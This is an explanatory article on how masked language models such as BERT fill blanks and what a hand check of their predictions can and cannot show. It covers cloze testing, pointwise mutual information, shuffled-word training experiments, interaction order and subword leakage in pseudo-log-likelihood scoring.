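# Checking a masked language model's predictions by hand: what it can and cannot show about learned context

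## How a masked language model fills a blank, and how people check it by hand

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by filling blanks. Training software hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides of each blank. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all.

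In a hand check, a person hides a word in a real sentence and judges the model's predictions for the gap. Anyone can do this with a trained model. People may conclude from a good result that the model has learned context. Context here means everything in the input except the word being predicted. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on how the model produces its predictions.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

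BERT reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own token, while others are split into pieces. In an example from the BERT paper, "flightless" becomes "flight" followed by a piece for "less". The vocabulary also includes a mask token, usually written [MASK], which marks a position whose content is missing.

The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller of BERT's two versions). In each layer every position takes in information from all the others, to the left and to the right, so the vector that comes out at a masked position carries traces of the whole surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, set out the last step. The network compares this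 vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry, which gives every token *w* a score *u*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

The output for one blank is a list of 30,000 probabilities. Some lists have a sharp peak and others are nearly flat. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges, 2026) measures this difference with entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. People who read a model's output usually look only at the top-k predictions, the k tokens with the highest probability. Even a nearly flat list has a top five, but its most likely token may have a probability of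 only two or three per cent.

During training, software compares the list with the token that originally stood in the gap. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, averaged over the set *M* of positions it had to predict:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid \text{altered text})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the network gives the true token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss depends only on the true token's probability. If the missing word was "delicious" and the network gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 whether the remaining probability went to "tasty" or to "gravel". Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over millions of passages.

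*Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes modern language models as by and large autoregressive, meaning that they generate text one token at a time, each from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin contrast this with masked prediction, using a sentence about Walden Pond. A next-word model receives "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and predicts what follows, while a masked model receives the same sentence with "water" missing and predicts the missing word. Only "The" comes before the gap, so nearly all the useful evidence comes after it, and a next-word model can't use that evidence to predict "water".

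BERT's training hides words because the model reads the context on both sides of each position. If it had to predict the next word while reading both sides, the answer would already be in its input. Masking removes the answer, but it means BERT is trained to predict only 15% of the tokens in a passage, while a next-word model is trained to predict every one. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly, but that the masked model overtook a left-to-right model almost immediately on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

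### BERT's recipe

BERT's training software selects 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The loss covers all the selected tokens. The BERT paper gives the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the selected token. The network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but sometimes it receives a sentence with a random replacement, such as "my dog is apple", or the original sentence. The correct answer is "hairy" in every case. Of all the tokens in a passage, 12% are masked, 1.5% are replaced with a random token, and 1.5% are selected but left unchanged.

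The mixture addresses a mismatch between BERT's original training, which uses mask tokens, and its later use, which mostly doesn't. Few people use BERT to fill blanks. Instead they fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of a job such as sorting reviews, and those examples contain no mask tokens. A network that had predicted only at masks might build useful vectors there and poor ones everywhere else. With the mixture, the network may have to predict any token in the passage, and any token may be wrong, so Devlin and colleagues argue that it has to keep a context-dependent representation of every position. The untouched tokens bias that representation towards the word actually present. The random ones also give the network a little practice at overriding a wrong word, which is relevant when a model corrects a typo.

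Their own test of the mixture showed a modest benefit. Accuracy on the sentence-pair test was almost the same with masks alone (84.3) as with the mixture (84.2). But when the researchers used BERT's vectors without fine-tuning to find names in text, the score was 94.0 with masks alone and 94.9 with the mixture. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) later found that models usually did worse with the mixture, so they dropped it. Someone checking a model other than BERT should not assume that it was trained with random replacements.

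The figure of 15% has even weaker support. Wettig and colleagues call it "mysterious" and trace it to a belief that heavier masking leaves too little context to learn from, while lighter masking wastes computation. In their experiments, large models did better at 40%. But Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained models of three sizes on one to five trillion tokens, far more than the 10 to 100 billion of the earlier studies, and found that classification and question answering scores fell at every size as the masking rate rose. Search scores improved with more masking and were best at 50%. They argue that earlier researchers confused how fast a model learns with how good it ends up. Random masking at 15% is still a common default, and Srinivasagan and colleagues used it as their baseline in 2026.

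### The cloze test

People used fill-in-the-blank tests long before neural networks. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, mention a completion test that Hermann Ebbinghaus used in 1897 to measure intellectual ability. In 1953, Wilson Taylor gave the procedure its modern form and named it "cloze", from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to complete a broken figure. He wanted to measure how readable a piece of prose is. In the standard version, the tester takes a passage of about 300 words, often leaves the first and last sentences whole, and deletes words at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or seventh word. Readers write a guess in each gap. Only the original word counts as correct, and the readers' total score measures how readable the passage is.

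Taylor deleted words at a fixed interval so that the blanks would "represent proportionately all kinds of words" in the text, both easy and hard. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's *Cloze Procedure* (2022), quotes the passage where Taylor distinguishes this from the sentence-completion exam, in which an examiner evaluates words beforehand and chooses which to delete. BERT's training closely resembles Taylor's procedure, since it deletes words at random and gives credit only for the original word. A hand check is usually more like the exam, because someone has chosen the blank and the check tests the reader, in this case the model, rather than the text.

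In 1956 Taylor proposed that cloze scores could measure readers' comprehension, and a dispute followed that resembled the later one about BERT. John Carroll objected in 1971 that scores depended on redundancy near the gap, and that people could fill some gaps correctly even in meaningless text if the grammatical cues were intact. Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 studies that tested whether cloze scores respond to anything beyond the sentence, and all but three found that they do. This partly answers Carroll, but it does not establish which blanks need the wider text. Špetla and Foltýnek conclude that the procedure measures different things depending on which words the tester deletes and how the tester scores the answers.

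Psychologists also used the test to measure a word's cloze probability, which is the share of people who fill a given blank with that word. Sterner, Stadler and Knolle (2026), in *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, collected completions for 619 German sentence openings from 231 people. After the opening "After gardening, she thoroughly washed her", 190 of 205 people wrote "hands", a cloze probability of 0.927. People agreed far less on "The little spider hid under the", where the most common answer, "bed", had a cloze probability of 0.230, followed by "table" at 0.115 and "couch" at 0.100. The most common answer averaged 0.46 across all the openings, so even a perfect imitator of the typical reader would often miss the word that a particular writer used.

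Cloze probabilities and softmax outputs both run from 0 to 1, but a cloze probability is the share of people who supplied a given word, while a softmax output is the weight a single network gives that word relative to the rest of its vocabulary. The available text may also differ. Sterner's participants had only the opening of each sentence, whereas a masked model filling a gap in mid-sentence also has the words that follow. A fair comparison needs the same words around the gap for both.

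### A hand check, step by step

To check a model's predictions for the sentence "The man went to the store and bought a gallon of milk for the children," a person picks a word to hide, such as "milk", and confirms that it is a single token, because masking only part of a word would leave the rest visible as a hint. They then replace the word with the mask token and run the sentence through the model, using a few lines of code or one of several web pages that need no code. The software sorts the probabilities for the masked position and prints the top five, which might be "milk" 0.44, "water" 0.15, "juice" 0.08, "wine" 0.05 and "gas" 0.04. The other 0.24 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. These figures are invented, but the format is the usual one.

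The checker then compares the predictions with the original word. Here "milk" ranks first, so the check looks like a success. If the original word had been "cider", the same list would contain no exact match, though every answer except perhaps "gas" would still be sensible. Cloze testers met this problem decades ago and have two main ways of scoring. Exact scoring accepts only the original word, while acceptable-answer scoring accepts any word that fits. Either method is defensible, but it is less defensible to count an exact match when there is one and fall back on "plausible" when there isn't, and nothing in an informal check prevents this.

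People do much of this checking to teach or to play. *Mask-Fill Explorer*, a page that accompanies a textbook chapter, runs a tiny masked model in the browser. The model, trained on 80 kilobytes of Shakespeare, predicts single characters instead of word pieces. A student clicks a letter to hide it, and the page shows the eight most likely candidates, with the original in green. On Shakespeare that the model did not train on, the right character is among the top five about 86% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the vocabulary has only 62 characters. Five random guesses would include the right one about 8% of the time, and five guesses at common letters would include it far more often.

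McCormick (2020), who writes machine-learning tutorials, gave BERT a series of jokes and flattering sentences to complete. BERT filled the gap in "difficult subjects in [blank] and natural language processing" with "computer linguistics", which is a good fit. It filled a gap for the name of a favourite beer with "a and ofs". Such gibberish is probably to be expected when a gap is several tokens long, because a masked model predicts each masked token independently of its choices for the others. McCormick concluded that BERT had picked up a good deal of world knowledge as well as language.

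People who train their own small models run the same check because the loss is only one number, while a few filled blanks quickly show whether the model produces words that fit or merely repeats "the". Linguists use blanks more deliberately. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences that researchers had written for experiments on human readers, each designed to isolate one kind of information. Unlike in a casual hand check, the choice of blanks followed a plan made before the model made any predictions.

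Other demonstrations let people look for associations. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, which Adam Pearce built in 2021, lets a visitor click on any word to read BERT's probabilities for it, then edit the sentence to see how they change. In a sentence about what people buy, replacing one US state with New York changes the high-ranking predictions from cattle and horses to clothes, books and art. BERT also predicts earlier birth years for people named Elsie than for people named Lauren, which matches the real population. But its top predictions for a year of birth also include 1800, 1900 and 2000, which Pearce attributes to round numbers being common in books and Wikipedia articles. A visitor who looked only at the two names could easily overestimate what BERT has learned about when people were born.

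### Masked models in 2026

The large chatbots are next-word models, but masked models are still widely used as encoders, networks that turn a text into vectors for other software to use. Park and colleagues say encoders are used to find documents for a chatbot to draw on, filter the data that larger models train on, and score answers during reinforcement learning. Encoders need relatively little compute to process very large amounts of text. *MrBERT* (2026) says they are still the core approach to representing texts as vectors for comparison. *NeoMME* (2026) summarises a comparison in which Orion Weller and colleagues gave masked encoders and next-word models matching shapes and training data. The encoders were better at classification and search but worse at generating text.

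ModernBERT, a later encoder from Benjamin Warner and colleagues, accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512, and was trained on two trillion tokens of English, according to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026). Researchers have also begun to combine masked-word prediction with next-word prediction in training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe in which an encoder switches to next-word prediction for a while and then returns to predicting masked words, with better results than predicting masked words throughout.

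For these jobs, skill at filling blanks is only a means, and the means and the end can come apart. Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. The loss kept falling to the end, so the models kept getting better at predicting hidden tokens, but their scores on classification and search stopped improving after one or two trillion at the latest. Wettig and colleagues found something stranger when they hid 80% of every passage. Their model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, exceeded 1,000, which is close to hopeless. After fine-tuning it still kept about 95% of the performance of a model trained at 15%. (With so little text left, a human reader would do badly too, and the figure does not mean that the model would fail on a single blank.)

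Masked diffusion language models, a newer family, generate text by starting from masked tokens and filling them in over several steps. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes training as learning to reverse a process that progressively replaces a text's tokens with masks. Because generation starts from nothing but masks, the model has to handle every degree of masking, whereas BERT was trained on only one. Some of these models, such as LLaDA, were trained this way from scratch. Others began as next-word models and were converted. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) study two of these, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, and note that conversion costs much less than training from scratch.

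Such a model can generate text quickly because it fills many positions at once. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls masking the dominant approach among text generators that apply diffusion directly to tokens, though it also finds rival methods competitive. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes Google's DiffusionGemma as a discrete diffusion model but does not say that it uses masks. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one high-end chip. Quality is the weak point so far. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma on every benchmark tried. The smaller model still relies on next-word prediction and uses diffusion only to speed it up.

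## What it can mean to say that a model has learned context

People say that a model has "learned context" both when it has learned which words tend to occur together and when it can work out who did what to whom. These abilities are very different, but a correct prediction is often compatible with either. One way to distinguish them is to ask which blanks each would be enough to fill. In the examples that follow, the hidden word is in square brackets.

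### Which blanks each kind of knowledge can fill

The least that a model can learn is how common each word is. A model that had learned only this would output the same probabilities at every blank, with "the" at or near the top. It would do well on "She put the keys on [the] table" and badly on "The dentist examined her [teeth]". Its correct answers could look as if they came from context, even though the model used only word frequency.

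To predict "teeth" in the dentist sentence, a model only needs to have learned which words occur together. It could ignore word order and predict "teeth" because "dentist" is among the visible words. BERT does respond to such associations. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment by Misra and colleagues, who put the single word "airplane" in front of "I want to become a [blank]" and found that BERT then gave "pilot" a higher probability. But an unordered set of words doesn't show where the gap is. In "She cut the bread [with] a sharp knife", the visible words, taken without their order, suggest "butter" or "slice" at least as strongly as "with".

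The words on either side of the gap in "bread [with] a" are enough to fill it, because "bread with a" is ordinary English and "bread butter a" isn't. A model can fill such gaps, and complete stock phrases like "as a matter of [fact]", if it has learned short sequences of words, called n-grams. A bigram is two words long and a trigram is three. Predictions based on short sequences can go wrong when the nearest words are misleading. In "The dogs that chased the cat [were] tired", the gap comes right after "cat", which favours "was", but the verb has to agree with "dogs".

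Predicting "were" in "The dogs that chased the cat [were] tired" takes grammar, since the verb has to agree with its subject, "dogs". Swapping the two nouns gives "The cat that chased the dogs [was] tired". The visible words are the same but the answer is different, so a model that ignores word order can't get both right. Grammar alone usually doesn't determine the answer, because most gaps can be filled by many grammatical words. In "The film was not bad, and we [liked] it", "hated" would be just as grammatical.

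In "The film was not bad, and we [liked] it", choosing "liked" depends on how "not" and "bad" combine. Suppose a model adds a fixed number of points to each candidate for every visible word, then picks the candidate with the most points. "Bad" adds points to "hated", so "not" has to add even more to "liked". But then "not" also favours "liked" in "The film was not good, and we [hated] it". No fixed set of points works for both sentences and for the same sentences without "not". To get all four right, the model needs an interaction, in which the effect of one word depends on another.

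The right word for some blanks depends on the situation the text describes. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) discuss the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." If a hidden name replaces "he", the answer is "Sid". If "convince" then changes to "understand", the answer becomes "Mark". Both names fit all the other words equally well, so the answer depends on who was explaining and what people hope to achieve by explaining.

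A network that gets this right is also computing an interaction among many words. The extra claim is that the interaction tracks the events in the text and would carry over to sentences unlike any in the training data. Even such a network couldn't fill every blank correctly, since a reader who fully understands "The little spider hid under the [bed]" still can't rule out "table".

For many blanks, several of these explanations could account for a correct answer. For instance, a model could probably predict "fact" from the words "as", "a", "matter" and "of" without using their order. So a correct answer is evidence for a particular kind of context use only when nothing simpler would have produced it.

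### Pointwise mutual information

A common way to put a number on context use is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares a word's probability in a context with its base rate. For a word *w* in a context *c*:

$$\text{PMI}(w; c) = \log P(w \mid c) - \log P(w)$$

Here *P(w | c)* is the probability the model gives the word at the blank, and *P(w)* is the word's share of all words in ordinary text. If the context makes no difference, the two are equal and the PMI is zero. PMI is also the amount by which context reduces the loss on the word, compared with a model that has learned only word frequencies. The figures below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

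| Blank | Word | Base rate | Probability in context | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She put the keys on ___ table | the | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| The dentist examined her ___ | teeth | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 8.29 |
| The dentist examined her ___ | molars | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 9.90 |
| The dentist examined her ___ | the | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −4.61 |

The context multiplied the probability of "teeth" by 4,000 and that of "the" by only 12. Someone who looks only at the top of the model's list would probably still count "the" as the more confident success, because its probability is 0.60 and that of "teeth" is 0.40. "Molars" has the highest PMI of all but might not make the top five. The negative value in the last row is also a sign of context use, because the words around the gap have made "the" far less likely than usual.

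A large PMI proves that the model used some of the context. A model that ignored context would give "teeth" the same low probability at every blank and could not raise it to 0.40 at this one. (The proof needs a fair base rate. If the base rate comes from newspapers and the model trained on dental textbooks, "teeth" could have a high PMI everywhere. Averaging the model's own predictions for the word over many blanks avoids this.)

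What the number can't show is which part of the context did the work, or how. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, split the probability of a word into contributions from the words before it. If *a* is the word just before *w*, and *b* the word before that, then

$$\log P(w \mid b, a) = \log P(w) + \text{PMI}(w; a) + \text{PMI}(w; b \mid a)$$

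where the last term is whatever *b* adds once *a* is already known. The same arithmetic works for any way of dividing up a context. Suppose that "dentist" on its own raises the probability of "teeth" from 0.0001 to 0.10, and the rest of the sentence raises it to 0.40. Then "dentist" accounts for 6.9 of the total of 8.3 and everything else for 1.4. Another model might reach 0.40 from "dentist" alone, and a third by analysing the whole sentence. All three have the same PMI, and a hand check on this one blank would not distinguish them.

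On one account, masked models also developed from models of association between pairs of words. Before BERT, many researchers used word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting words from those nearby. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) notes that this training comes close to learning a version of PMI for pairs of words, and describes four steps from word2vec to BERT: break words into pieces, replace the few nearby words with the whole sentence minus the target word, replace the simple comparison of two vectors with many layers of attention (in which each position takes in information from the others), and add a great deal of data and computing power. This leaves open how much the attention layers learn beyond pairwise association, which Sinha and colleagues tested in an experiment.

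### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a masked model with BERT's architecture and a revised training recipe, from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence so that none kept its place. Shuffling preserves co-occurrence, because the same words still share a sentence, but removes most of the grammar. In a milder version, they kept chunks of four words together and shuffled the chunks. They also trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes co-occurrence as well.

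Then they tested the models in two ways. They fine-tuned each one on normally ordered text for tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They also tested word prediction without fine-tuning, by masking a word and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical form (such as "were") than to the ungrammatical one ("was"), a test on which guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Average change after fine-tuning (points) | Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences (%) | Constructed minimal pairs (%) | Agreement with substituted words (%) |
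|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | – | 91.2 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Shuffled in chunks of four | −1.3 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Shuffled word by word | −3.3 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Word frequencies only | −18 | 65.4 | 50.1 | 60.9 |

The paper is best known for the first column of results, where a model that had never seen a normally ordered sentence before fine-tuning lost only 3.3 points on average on the accuracy-based tasks, while a model with only word frequencies to learn from lost 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that statistics about which words occur together largely explain the success of masked training. They acknowledge that the tasks may not need word order, or that the models may pick up what they need during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy fell only slightly on two of the tasks and noticeably on the others, so both explanations seem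 to be partly right.

For someone checking predictions by hand, the direct tests matter more, because a hand check involves no fine-tuning. Like the sentence about the dogs and the cat, the Wikipedia sentences have another noun between the subject and its verb. On these sentences, shuffling lowered the model's score by 32 points. It did no better than the model that had learned only frequencies, whose scores varied a good deal between training runs. Keeping chunks of four words together barely helped, although it almost closed the gap on the fine-tuned tasks. So the natural-order model must be using something longer than a four-word sequence to fill these blanks.

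The results on constructed minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test, support the same conclusion. When other words of the same type replaced the originals (last column), shuffling made almost no difference. But the standard deviations there were about 12 points for the natural-order model and 14 for the shuffled one, so the comparison is weak evidence. On ordinary text, perplexity rose steadily as the shuffling became more thorough, so losing word order did make the models worse at predicting hidden words in general, even if it did little harm once they were fine-tuned.

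### Did shuffling remove the order?

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. The main trace arose because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed next to each other in the right sequence. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions matter. In short sentences, some words also end up beside their original neighbours by chance. Sentence length is also a faint trace, because some words appear mostly in short set phrases, such as "thank" in "thank you".

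To see whether these traces had any effect, Ravishankar and colleagues took the models' vectors for two words from an ordinary sentence and trained a simple classifier to say which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the natural-order model and 72% for the shuffled one. For a model trained without position information, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. So the shuffled RoBERTa isn't a pure co-occurrence model, and its small loss of 3.3 points doesn't measure what co-occurrence alone can do.

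They also argue that the fine-tuned tasks were too easy. On two harder tasks, the shuffled model was only 1.75 points behind on average, much as before. On six others, including the puzzles about Sid and Mark, the average gap was 8.1 points. On WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles with two possible answers each, the natural-order model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. WinoGrande's makers had filtered out examples that a model could solve through word associations, which probably explains why word order mattered more. Even the natural-order model was not far above chance, so these results show that filling such blanks requires word order, but not that RoBERTa was good at it.

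A later study, *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024), tested the same shuffled models for factual knowledge. It used analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA" and found only slight differences from the natural-order model. The analogy test probably measures something other than factual knowledge, because the model trained on randomly drawn words did about as well, and it can hardly have learned which city is the capital of which country. The slight differences therefore don't show that facts of this kind come from co-occurrence alone.

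Order is also hard to separate from co-occurrence because the words in an ordinary sentence often have only one sensible order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GPT-2, an early next-word model from OpenAI. The model received a stretch of text and the next seven words, with their order hidden, and scored all 5,040 possible orders. The true order scored highest 83% of the time. There are exceptions, such as the paper's pair "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" and "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", but finding them takes a deliberate search. The words in a sentence picked from a newspaper will usually imply their own order, so correctly predicting a masked word in it won't show whether the model needed the order.

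In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical explanation, for an artificial case, of why a model that only fills blanks would learn grammar. They generated text from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building phrases in which each rule has a probability. The text has the structure of English but no meaning, so associations between words like "dentist" and "teeth" can't help. They proved that the Inside-Outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss on masked words in such text. The algorithm parses a sentence by weighing every way of dividing it into phrases according to its probability.

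A model doesn't have to parse very precisely to fill in blanks. The full grammar had about 1,600 categories of words and phrases. When the researchers ran the algorithm with only the 65 most useful, its perplexity rose from 50.8 to 55.2, an increase of less than 10%. So a rough grasp of grammar helps a model a lot in training on blanks, and a finer grasp adds only a little. Real text also has meaning, which gives a model other ways to find the missing word, and the proof doesn't show which way BERT uses for any given blank.

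### Interactions of higher order

Shuffling destroys all the grammar at once. Another approach is to limit how many words can interact. The order of an interaction is the number of tokens involved, including the hidden one. The link between "dentist" and "teeth" has order two, and the combination of "not", "bad" and "liked" has order three. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied when a masked model learns interactions of each order. Because natural text isn't limited in this way, they generated text with interactions only up to a certain order.

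Their tool was a simplified network with what they call factored attention. In ordinary attention, the amount that one position takes from another depends on the words at both. In factored attention it depends only on the positions. A single layer can therefore do no more than add up separate contributions from the visible tokens, like the points system that failed on "not bad", and it captures interactions of order two. Between layers, the network squares its values. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together in pairs, so with two layers a prediction can depend on products of two visible tokens, with three layers on products of four, and so on. Counting the hidden token as well, *n* layers capture interactions up to order

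$$2^{\,n-1} + 1$$

which comes to 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

The researchers trained these networks on real text and used them to make what they call clones. They went through genuine passages 20 times, hiding one token at a time and replacing it with a token that the network proposed, until the passages followed the network's statistics. Some of the passages came from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. In the clone of order three, a story about a restless cat had turned into phrases like "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". In the clone of order nine, short stretches made sense but full sentences did not. A clone made with an ordinary BERT contained "a small puppy who was buzzing in a basket", which is grammatical but odd.

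Finally, they trained a small BERT-like model with four layers on the real text and measured its loss on the clones as training went on. On the other source, a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103, the losses on the different clones stayed close together for about the first 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the loss on the low-order clones levelled off, while the loss on the high-order ones kept falling. On TinyStories, the model stopped improving on the clone of order three after about 10,000 training steps and on the clone of order nine after about 30,000. It was still improving on the clone of order 33 when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small next-word model showed the same pattern.

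This is good evidence that a masked model learns more than pairwise association, and that later in training it largely learns combinations of many words. However, the sampling method may leave traces of the original passages in the clones, as Rende and colleagues acknowledge. The order of an interaction is also only a count of tokens, so an interaction of order nine could be a rule of grammar, a long idiom or a memorised line from a song. And the losses are averages over whole collections of text, so they don't show whether the model used any high-order interaction in a particular sentence, and most blanks in ordinary text may not need one.

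### What models learn first

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) reports a similar progression from simple statistics to more complex ones. Early in training, the models' predictions came close to plain word frequencies, then to bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. Some of the models read in both directions, as BERT does.

Most of the recent work concerns next-word models. Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 snapshots of such models, with three architectures and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. As training progressed, the predictions of all the models followed word frequency first, then sequences of two, three, four and five words in turn. The researchers then tried to predict the models' log probabilities from a word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding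 words. These three simple measures explained the most variation early in training, when their share peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but after the first few steps it never dropped below half.

Simple statistics could account for at least half of the variation in what even a large model predicts. The model may not compute its predictions from them, though. Words that often follow a phrase usually do so for good reasons, so a model that understood every sentence perfectly would still agree with the statistics much of the time. But an ordinary correct prediction is weak evidence of anything deeper. Any more complex use of context would have to be in the part of the variation that the statistics leave unexplained, and that part grew as the largest models improved.

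The same progression appears in individual tokens. For each token in a text, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. Models first learned the tokens that need only a short context, and the average time of learning rose steadily with the length of context needed, up to tokens that need more than 256 tokens. A hand check on a single sentence can't test the tokens that need the longest contexts, because the sentence is too short to provide them.

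Later learning seems to add to earlier learning rather than replace it. Wang and colleagues studied two next-word models from the Pythia family, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies alone after 128 and 256 of the 143,000 training steps, and then moved away. But information about frequency remained easy to extract from the models' internal vectors. Michaelov and colleagues found that fully trained models still gave common words somewhat more probability than the surrounding words justified. A trained model therefore probably uses several kinds of knowledge at once, even when filling a blank that requires only one.

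These trends are averages, and they can hide abrupt changes, such as the sudden appearance of grammar in some masked models. There is also evidence that simple patterns aren't always short and local. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned small artificial languages, in which words were grouped into categories and those into broader ones. Before the models learned the narrow categories, they treated all the members of a broad category alike and predicted sequences they had never seen in training. According to the study, its results are hard to extend to models of real language, but they suggest that a model can have a rough general pattern before it has the details. A sensible prediction for an unfamiliar sentence may therefore come from an early and fairly crude stage of learning.

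## What one prediction measures, and how the set-up can inflate it

The predicted probability measures how well one token fits one position, given every other token in the input. The person who sets up the check determines those other tokens, often without noticing. A tokeniser may split the hidden word and leave half of it visible, or an article before the gap may rule out most candidates. Such details can change the probability a lot without any change to the model, and the most common ones raise it.

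### Pieces of the hidden word

BERT has no token for "souvenir", so it splits the word into three pieces, "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Suppose a checker hides only the first piece in "The traveler lost the souvenir". The model still receives "##uven ##ir", and hardly anything except "so" can come before that. It will predict "so" with great confidence even if it has learned nothing about what travellers carry. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) use this example in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* to show within-word leakage, a now well-known fault in which the unmasked pieces of a word help the model predict the masked one. BERT's training included many such blanks, because random masking often hid one piece of a word and left the others.

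Kauf and Ivanova were interested in scores for whole sentences. A next-word model can score a sentence by adding up the log probability of each token given the ones before it. A masked model offers no such chain, so Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities of the true tokens. The result is the pseudo-log-likelihood. For a sentence *S* of *n* tokens,

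$$\text{PLL}_{\text{original}}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

where the backslash means "without", so that the model sees the whole sentence except token *t*. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a better fit. A word in three pieces adds three terms to the sum, and leakage affects all of them.

Kauf and Ivanova tested two corrections. Both go through the sentence word by word, and through the |*w*| pieces of each word *w*:

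$$\text{PLL}_{\text{left-to-right}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(s_{w,t} \mid S_{\setminus \{s_{w,t'} :\, t' \geq t\}})$$

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{whole-word}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(s_{w,t} \mid S_{\setminus w})$$

The left-to-right version masks the current piece and all later pieces of the same word, so the model can use "so" to predict "##uven" but not the other way round. The whole-word version masks every piece of the word for each prediction. Both versions leave all the other words in the sentence visible. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how far apart the three scores can be.

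| Scoring method | so | ##uven | ##ir | Sum of logs for "souvenir" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Left-to-right | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.98 | −7.4 |
| Whole-word | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | −18.6 |

The original method makes "souvenir" look almost certain. A common one-token word such as "keys", with a probability of 0.05, would score far lower, at −3.0. This inflation affects rare words most, since tokenisers mainly split uncommon words. The whole-word method scores split words too low. It makes the model predict "##ir" without seeing "so ##uven", although almost nothing else can follow those two pieces, and the resulting low probability reduces the word's score.

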